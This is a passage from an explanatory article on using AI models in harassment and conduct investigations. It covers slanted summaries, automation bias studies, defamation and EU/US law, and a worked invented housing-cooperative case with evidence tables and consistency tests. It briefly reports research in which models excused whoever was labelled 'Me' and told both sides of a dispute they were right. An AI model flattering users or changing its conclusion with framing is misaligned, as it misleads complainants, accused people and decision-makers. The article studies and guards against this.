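| Labels | "The harassment" and "the victim" | "The misunderstanding" and "the accuser" |
| Verbs | Greg "admitted" that they met alone. | Greg "explained" that they met alone. |
| Length | Nine sentences on the remarks and one on his denial | Two sentences on the remarks and seven on her work |

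Neither summary contains a finding, but a manager could read either one and feel sure what happened. "Admitted" suggests that Greg conceded something, although he never disputed the meeting. "The misunderstanding" implies that something innocent took place, which even Greg doesn't claim, since he denies making the remarks.

Links to the evidence won't reveal this bias, because it is in the selection and the wording, and every sentence in both summaries could still have a correct citation. Equal length won't fix it either, because a model that gives Nadia's account and Greg's short denial 100 words each has to cut hers or pad his.

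Organizing the summary by allegation works better. Under "explicit remarks in the one-to-one meeting", the model gives Nadia's account, then Greg's answer, then each piece of evidence and its source. It uses "said" or "wrote" for both people. If Greg has not answered an allegation, the summary should make clear whether anyone asked him about it.

The officer can test the summary by giving it to a colleague who doesn't know the case and asking which person the writer believed. If the colleague can tell, the summary needs more work.

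### Do reviewers defer to AI drafts?

Leaving the decision to a person protects Nadia and Greg only if that person is willing to disagree with the model. The experiments on lie detectors showed that AI verdicts can increase accusations, though people also resist the verdicts. Research on other tasks suggests that even experts can follow bad suggestions.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after showing them a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists could check the suggestion against the scan, but an investigator has no comparable record of what Greg said.

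Drafting help can also influence people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favor one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey showed that their own opinions had moved toward it.

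Neither experiment involved workplace complaints, and an investigator who has met both people may hold firmer views than someone writing a short post about social media. But an officer can reduce the risk with little effort by writing down a provisional view, with reasons, before reading the model's assessment. The officer then has to explain any difference between the two. An officer who reads the assessment first may no longer have an independent view to compare with it.

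An employer that lets models draft assessments should also check how well people review the drafts. If officers approve 98 drafts out of 100 without a change, the drafts may be excellent, or the officers may not be reading them. The employer could find out by planting errors in practice files, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong witness, and counting how many the officers catch.

For a complaint like Nadia's, the model should probably do more than organize the evidence but stop short of open weighing. Once the officer has written a provisional view, the model can explain what a piece of evidence supports and what it leaves open. It should not declare either person more credible overall, and it should draft a finding only from reasons the officer supplies. It can go further when the answer doesn't depend on believing anyone. If Carl says he arrived at ten and the door log shows him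 entering at 10:20, the model can write that his account conflicts with the log.

### An allegation with a name attached

Summaries often reach people who never see the files they come from. Suppose a model's chronology contains the line "February 6: Greg makes sexual remarks to Nadia." A manager copies it into a transfer file, and two years later someone reads it when deciding whether to promote Greg. The investigation may have found nothing, but the line doesn't show that. "Nadia reports that Greg made sexual remarks on February 6" stays true whatever the investigator finds, and a note of the outcome should be kept with it.

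Repeating an allegation can also be defamation, or harming someone's reputation with a false statement to others. In American and English law, people who repeat a defamatory claim can generally be held liable as if they had made it. Adding "Nadia reports that" makes the record accurate but is not a complete defense. Employers usually have some legal protection when they share an allegation in good faith with people who need it for the investigation. They can lose that protection by spreading the allegation too widely, which is a good reason for a treasurer not to send a model's summary to the members' mailing list.

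*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT, asked about a lawsuit, falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned of possible errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A manager who receives an AI-written summary from HR gets no such warning and has good reason to believe the summary.

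Confidentiality is a separate problem, because an allegation can leak before anyone writes a report. Henderson told HR Dive that even with a paid, closed system, the provider can access the material and a court could order the provider to hand it over. Removing names helps less in a small workplace, where a description such as "the only night-shift forklift driver" identifies the person to everyone who works there.

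The officer's questions to the model may also be disclosed in a lawsuit. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* says American employers should expect opposing lawyers to ask managers how they used generative AI in relation to the employee who is suing. A prompt such as "give me reasons to doubt Nadia" would look bad in court, even if the officer had also asked for reasons to doubt Greg.

Knight and Gray, whose article SHRM republished, tell British employers never to enter personal or confidential information into a public AI tool. They also advise against using AI to process especially sensitive data, such as health information, unless this is strictly necessary for the investigation. They add that employees have a general right to know when an investigation uses AI.

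### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, including human oversight, on uses it classes as high-risk. Two high-risk categories matter for complaints. One is employment, which includes promotion, termination and performance monitoring, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* notes. The other covers AI that helps judges research facts and apply the law, or that people use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", as Aceris Law quotes the Act.

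These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the EU AI Act's high-risk categories in May 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* explains that dispute resolution counts as high-risk under the draft if its outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system remains high-risk even if a person is involved in the process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A developer also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the test is whether the whole system shapes the outcome. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* adds that even the final guidelines will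 not be legally binding.

A European version of the AI arbitrator would therefore probably be high-risk, even though a person signs the award, and so would a grievance tool designed to recommend dismissals. A tool that only summarizes might not be, because the Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. An internal grievance may not count as alternative dispute resolution, so the employment category is likely to matter more for Nadia and Greg.

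Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover software that scores how nervous Greg sounds in an interview but not software that scores his written statement, even though that score could be just as worthless.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies now. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal surely has such an effect. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

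A manager's signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a model's rating of Greg's credibility could count as the decision if the manager nearly always follows such ratings. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than EU law does, but people can still contest them and ask for a person to intervene.

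American rules vary by state, and most address discrimination or privacy rather than how to weigh testimony. HR Dive reports that since October 2025 California has banned automated systems that discriminate against employees on protected grounds. The state's privacy regulations cover decisions on demotion, suspension and termination when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Businesses that already use technology this way have until January 1, 2027, to comply. Human review exempts a system from those regulations only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

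Illinois law is more directly relevant to a complaint because it covers discipline and discharge. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell employees when they use AI in those decisions, and they may not use it in a way that discriminates. New York City's narrower rules cover hiring and promotion. Henderson expects that regulators will eventually address AI in workplace investigations specifically.

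### What developers tell their models

When Greg uses a chatbot at home to write his response, workplace policies and most of these laws do little to protect Nadia. Her protection depends largely on how the developer trained the model to treat people outside the conversation.

Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, Claude works for the people who instruct it but should still consider the interests of others. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing them. The constitution's standards for a good professional also include not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. Claude could therefore help Greg present his side as strongly as the facts allow and would not owe Nadia an equal defense, but it should refuse to make up a grudge and attribute it to her.

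OpenAI took a different approach in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how it intends its models to behave. The Spec told models not to flatter users or let the phrasing of a question change the factual part of the answer. Greg and Nadia should therefore get the same account of what a text message shows. The Spec also restricted the disclosure of private or sensitive information about people.

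These documents describe how developers intend models to behave. Actual behavior can fall far short, as in the experiments where models excused whoever was labeled "Me". The documents' guidance also depends heavily on what the user discloses. A model that follows either document can still write Greg a persuasive letter from a one-sided story, because it cannot detect what he left out. It can mark which statements about Nadia rest only on his word and, before drafting anything, prompt him for what she would say about them.

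## An invented dispute in a housing cooperative, worked through

Alder Court is a fictional housing cooperative of 36 flats, whose members own the building together and elect a board. At a members' meeting on May 12, a resident named Irene asks about missing invoices for roof repairs. She later says that the treasurer, Paul, threatened her after the meeting. He denies it. A conduct committee of five volunteers has to deal with her complaint, and its secretary, Hana, who has no vote, wants to use a language model. By June 8 she has these documents, all of them invented:

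- The members' group chat for May 12. At 8:50 p.m. the chair writes that the meeting has closed. At 8:58 Paul writes, "Locking up. Somebody left a blue umbrella." At 9:03 Irene replies, "Mine! I'll get it tomorrow. Night all."
- Irene's message to her friend Beth at 9:11 that night: "In the kitchen just now Paul told me I'll lose my flat if I keep asking about the invoices. I'm shaking."
- Irene's statement of June 2: "I had already left the kitchen when Paul stopped me in the corridor and told me I'd lose my flat if I kept asking. He was jabbing his keys at me."
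- Statements of June 3 from Beth and another friend, Lucas, who both write that Paul threatened to evict Irene. Beth knows this from the message, and Lucas from coffee with Irene on May 13.
- Paul's reply of June 4: "I never threatened her. I said that if the roof loan falls through, we could all lose our flats. I went home as soon as the meeting closed."
- A statement of June 6 from Samir, whose front door opens onto the corridor: "At about nine I heard Paul through my door. He said something like 'lose the flat' or 'lose the flats'. I didn't catch the rest."
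- A letter of June 8 from Gordon, who left the cooperative in 2024 after Paul reported his unpaid charges to the board. He writes that in 2023 Paul told him he'd be out if he kept asking about the accounts, and that he emailed the chair about it at the time. Lucas had told him about Irene's complaint.

### What the committee does first

Alder Court has no HR department. Neither do most open-source software communities, and several of them have published their procedures for handling complaints.

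Protecting Irene comes before weighing the evidence. Under the charter of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2023), which hosts open-source projects, any one committee member can take temporary action in an emergency. The committee then confirms or reverses it, and permanent action needs a majority of the members who have no conflict of interest. At Alder Court, one member could arrange for the chair to answer Irene's questions about the invoices for now, without deciding what Paul said.

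Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid among neighbors. The Python Software Foundation lets acquaintances of either person take part, but not friends, relatives or close colleagues. Under that rule, one committee member has to step aside because she serves on the board with Paul, and another because he is Irene's cousin. The remaining three could bring in somebody from a neighboring cooperative. rOpenSci's *Template To Handle Code of Conduct Incidents Reports* (2025), written for a community of scientific programmers, suggests seeking this kind of outside help.

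Hana gathers the evidence and the committee decides, which is also how CNCF divides the work. Irene and Paul live in the same building, so before Hana writes to Paul, she should ask Irene whether contacting him could put Irene at risk. Kubernetes' *Code of Conduct Committee Incident Reporting and Response Process* includes a similar question in its planning.

The guides differ on when to hear from the person accused. Bioconductor's *incident response*, from a project that makes software for biologists, tells the committee to send that person an account of the allegation and ask for their view before it votes. The Carpentries' *Code of Conduct Incident Response Procedure and Enforcement Guidelines*, from a group that teaches researchers to code, lists telling people that their behavior "was deemed inappropriate" before giving them a chance to state their view. Bioconductor's order is better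 when the event is disputed, because Paul can't usefully answer a decision the committee has already made.

If Irene first complains in person, Hana should write down what she says and read it back to her. Aurora and Gardiner (2018) recommend this in their guide for volunteer communities because a spoken report changes slightly each time somebody repeats it. Something similar has already happened here, since Irene wrote "lose my flat" and both of her friends wrote "evict".

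Before Hana pastes anything into a model, she should replace the names. *The Block and Tackle of Django's Code of Conduct Working Group*, from the Django Software Foundation, describes how the group gives every case and every reported person a code name, such as "Blue Jay", and keeps the real names in a separate, restricted spreadsheet. The group generates the code names inside its own spreadsheet to avoid sending sensitive data to an outside service. Even with code names, a neighbor who reads "the treasurer" will recognize Paul, so Hana still needs an approved account.

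### The evidence table

Hana asks the model to list each claim without weighing it, and to write "unknown" where the file has no answer.

| Claim | Speaker | How the speaker knows | First said | Depends on | Conflicts with | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul told Irene she would lose her flat if she kept asking. | Irene | Heard it | May 12, 9:11 p.m. | Her memory | Paul's version | The words she remembers; anything more Samir heard |
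| He said it in the kitchen. | Irene | Was there | May 12, 9:11 p.m. | Her memory | Her June 2 statement | Ask her, and separately ask Paul, where they stood |
| He said it in the corridor. | Irene | Was there | June 2 | Her memory; other influences unknown | Her May 12 message | The same questions; a hearing test at Samir's door |
| He jabbed his keys at her. | Irene | Saw it | June 2 | Her memory; possibly the chat about locking up | Nothing yet | Ask how she knows; ask Paul what he was holding |
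| He said everyone could lose their flats if the loan fell through. | Paul | Said it | June 4 | His memory | Irene's version | Minutes showing whether the loan came up |
| He went home as soon as the meeting closed. | Paul | His own movements | June 4 | His memory | His 8:58 message | Ask him about the message |
| Paul said something like "lose the flat" or "lose the flats". | Samir | Heard it through a door | June 6 | His hearing; earlier talk unknown | Nothing; it fits both versions | Ask what else he heard and whom he had talked to |
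| Paul threatened to evict Irene. | Beth | Read Irene's message | June 3 | Irene | Paul's version | Beth's phone, for the message and its time |
| Paul threatened to evict Irene. | Lucas | Irene told him on May 13 | June 3 | Irene | Paul's version | Ask what words Irene used |
| Paul threatened Gordon in 2023. | Gordon | Heard it | June 8; he says 2023 | His memory; Lucas had told him Irene's story | Unknown; nobody has asked Paul | The 2023 email |

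The fifth column is there so that Irene, Beth and Lucas aren't counted as three witnesses. Metales and colleagues found that models made this mistake with copied reports. The keys and the change of room have separate rows because the first is a new detail and the second is a contradiction. Krix and colleagues found that new details were usually right but contradictory ones usually weren't.

The last column is Hana's to-do list. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, has its committee check each report for missing information and decide who will follow up with witnesses. Some of Hana's steps take only minutes. For example, somebody can stand in the kitchen and talk at the volume of an argument while Hana listens behind Samir's door. If she hears nothing, either Paul was in the corridor when Samir heard him or Samir is mistaken about what he heard.

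### A poor summary and a good one

The committee also wants something shorter to read. This is a poor summary of the file:

> On May 12, Paul cornered Irene in the corridor, jabbed his keys at her and threatened to evict her. She reported it the same night and has been largely consistent since. Four people support her: Samir overheard the threat, Beth and Lucas confirm it, and Gordon's experience shows a pattern. Paul denies everything, but the group chat proves he lied about leaving early.

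This is a better one:

> Irene says that after the May 12 meeting Paul told her she would lose her flat if she kept asking about the roof invoices. Paul says he told her that everyone could lose their flats if the roof loan fell through. They agree that they spoke and that he mentioned losing flats. Irene messaged Beth at 9:11 that night that it happened in the kitchen, but in her June 2 statement she said it happened in the corridor and added that Paul jabbed his keys at her. Paul says he went home as soon as the meeting closed, but the chat shows that it closed at 8:50 and that he was locking up at 8:58. Samir heard Paul through a door say something like "lose the flat" or "lose the flats" and missed the rest. Beth and Lucas repeat what Irene told them. Gordon says Paul made a similar threat to him in 2023 and that he emailed the chair about it, but the email is not in the file. Paul reported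 Gordon's unpaid charges in 2024. Nobody has asked Paul about the keys, the 8:58 message or Gordon's claim.

| Poor summary | Good summary | What the poor version gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "threatened to evict her" | "Irene says that ... Paul told her she would lose her flat" | It states the allegation as a fact, in her friends' stronger word. |
| "reported it the same night" | "messaged Beth" | It turns a private message into a formal report. |
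| "largely consistent" | Gives both rooms and the later detail | It hides the contradiction. |
| "Samir overheard the threat" | Gives both phrases he may have heard | It picks the reading that suits Irene. |
| "Beth and Lucas confirm it" | "repeat what Irene told them" | It counts one source three times. |
| "shows a pattern" | Gives the letter, the dispute and the missing email | It treats an unproved allegation as proof of another. |
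| "denies everything" | Gives his version of the remark | It leaves out the only innocent explanation in the file. |
| "proves that he lied" | Gives the two times | A wrong time can be a mistake. |

A summary could favor Paul just as easily by opening with "Night all", moving on to the two different rooms and ending with Gordon's grudge.

### When the committee asks for a weighing

Suppose the committee now wants an AI system's help in weighing the evidence under the preponderance standard. Its members should write down their own provisional views before they consult it, since Dratsch and colleagues found that even experienced radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions. They should also ask about the event rather than about who is more credible: "Is it more likely than not that Paul told Irene she would lose her flat if she kept asking about the invoices?"

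The best evidence for Irene's account is her message to Beth. She sent it no more than 21 minutes after the meeting closed, before anyone had interviewed her, and it links the flat to the invoices. She would very probably have sent such a message if Paul had threatened her. She might also have sent it if he had only talked about the loan, because a remark about losing flats could sound like a warning from a man she had just questioned in public.

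Most of the remaining evidence does little to show which version is right. Samir's fragment fits both, and the difference is one letter. Paul was locking up, so he probably had keys in his hand whether or not he jabbed them at anyone. His mistake about when he left counts slightly against his accuracy, but he admits the conversation, so the mistake doesn't place him anywhere he denies being. Aurora and Gardiner warn committees about abusers who deny the allegation, attack the accuser and then pose as the victim. That can happen, but so far Paul has only denied the allegation, which an innocent treasurer would also do.

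Irene could have written "Night all" even if Paul frightened her, though somebody on the committee may argue otherwise. People are often polite in a message to 35 other households, whatever has just happened to them, and the chat doesn't show whether she wrote it before or after Paul spoke to her.

Gordon's letter could become the most important evidence, but it isn't yet, because he has a reason to hurt Paul and had heard Irene's story before he wrote it. If the 2023 email exists, it predates both the quarrel over Gordon's charges and Irene's complaint, so his grudge would hardly matter.

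Given what is in the file so far, the model should answer that the result depends mainly on how to read one message, and that the committee should not decide until Hana has finished her list. Two invented endings show how much her list can affect the result.

In one possible outcome, the former chair finds Gordon's email, which describes the same threat. When asked what else he heard, Samir, who hadn't been told about Irene's account, adds the words "keep on asking". Those words don't fit Paul's version. The committee could properly find that Paul made the threat, even though some doubt remains.

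In the other ending, the former chair has no such email and remembers no complaint. The minutes show that the board had warned members that evening that the lender could take the building. Samir can add nothing. When Hana asks Irene which words she remembers, Irene says she is no longer sure whether Paul said "your flat" or "our flats", or whether he mentioned the invoices or she made that connection herself. The right answer is then "not established", though nothing here suggests that Irene made up her account.

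The guides differ on what should follow. CNCF accepts that a committee may be unable to reach a conclusion, for example when two recollections conflict and there is no other evidence. WordPress' *Incident report response procedure*, which covers events for users of the website software, lets the team respond to a serious report it can't substantiate by asking somebody to stay away from events or official roles for six months to two years. Aurora and Gardiner apply the preponderance standard but want committees to lean toward action, because most of the mistakes they see come from delay or from ignoring a valid complaint. As consultants, they may hear less often from people a committee wrongly expelled.

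Their guide also excludes communities where expulsion would directly deprive somebody of legal rights. A housing cooperative that ends a membership may be taking away a home, so at Alder Court it makes sense to lean toward action only when the measure would burden Paul little. The board could have two people answer every question about the accounts, or publish the roof invoices to all members, which would also remove the reason for the alleged threat. Ending his membership would require a finding and a much more thorough investigation.

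The committee should record the reasons for its decision, as rOpenSci's template requires, and let either person appeal. WordPress allows seven days to appeal and Bioconductor allows thirty. Under the Django Software Foundation's *Django Code of Conduct*, requests for reconsideration go to the foundation's board. An appeal to the board would work here only if Paul and his close colleagues stood aside.

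### Three checks on the model's answer

If the committee wants to use the model's weighing of the testimony, Hana should test it first. She runs the original request twice, in separate conversations, because a model that gives different answers to the same text has already failed the test. Then she makes three changes to the request, one at a time.

For the name check, she swaps "Irene" and "Paul" throughout, along with the pronouns, so the treasurer is now Irene and the resident who complains is Paul. The accused is still the treasurer, because a treasurer's power over members' accounts is part of the evidence. The model should reach the same conclusion about the treasurer as before.

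For the order check, she restores the names and reverses the documents, so Gordon's letter comes first and the group chat last. She leaves the dates unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that text order alone could change a model's choice.

For the third check, she changes only the introduction. One version begins, "I'm a resident, and our treasurer threatened me," and the other, "I'm the treasurer, and a resident has falsely accused me." The same documents follow both. Farzi and colleagues found that models blamed an attacker less when his messages were labeled "Me". The tone of the reply can reasonably differ between the two versions, but both replies should reach the same conclusion about the remark.

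Suppose Hana gets these invented results.

| Version | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Original, first run | Established |
| Original, second run | Established |
| Names swapped | Established |
| Documents reversed | Not established |
| Told by the resident | Established |
| Told by the treasurer | Not established |

None of the changes added any evidence, so the committee should set aside the model's conclusion and decide from the evidence table instead of counting this as four votes to two. Hana should also not keep rewording the request until every version agrees, because she would then be choosing the answer herself.

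The failed runs can still be useful. If the model gave more weight to "Night all" when the chat came last, Hana can ask the committee to discuss that message openly and ask Irene when she wrote it. Hana should keep all six answers in the file.

Even six matching answers could all be wrong, because a model that counts Beth and Lucas as witnesses to the remark will probably do so in every version.

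### Replies to one person and to the committee

Irene may not wait for the committee. Suppose she pastes her message and her statement into a chatbot that evening and asks, "Am I right?" Cheng and colleagues found that models often told both sides of a conflict that they were not in the wrong, so a plain yes would be worth little to her. A better reply might be:

> That sounds like a frightening end to the evening. Do you feel safe at home tonight? I can't tell you whether Paul threatened you, because I have only your account. If he did say you would lose your flat for asking about invoices, that's serious, and you have good reason to report it. I'd keep your message to Beth exactly as it is. It mentions the kitchen and your statement mentions the corridor, so the committee will probably ask you about that. You can tell them what you remember, including anything you're unsure of. Do you remember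 Paul's words, or mainly what you understood him to mean?

The reply points out the contradiction because Irene is better off hearing about it now than in the interview. It doesn't suggest an explanation, because she might adopt it even if she doesn't remember things happening that way.

Paul should get the same treatment if he asks. The chatbot can sympathize and still point out that his 8:58 message doesn't fit what he wrote about going home. The Django Software Foundation usefully advises accused people to describe what happened from their own perspective and to keep to details rather than interpretations. It also asks them to think about how to repair harm. A chatbot should be careful with that part before anyone has made a finding, since it could push Paul to apologize for something he didn't do.

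A committee member might ask the model more bluntly, "Who is lying?" It could answer:

> The file doesn't show that anyone is lying. Paul may have said that everyone could lose their flats, and Irene may have heard a threat to hers, in which case both are honest and she misunderstood him. The file also doesn't rule out that Paul made the threat and is denying it, or that Irene made it up. Paul's account of when he left conflicts with the group chat, and Irene's two accounts place the remark in different rooms, but either could be an ordinary mistake. You only have to decide whether Paul more likely than not told Irene she would lose her flat if she kept asking, not who is lying. Before you decide, it would help to look for Gordon's 2023 email, ask Samir what else he heard, and ask Irene and Paul separately where they stood and what words they remember.

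The member may reply that Paul is obviously lying, because he said he went straight home. The model should keep its answer and suggest that Hana ask Paul about the eight minutes.
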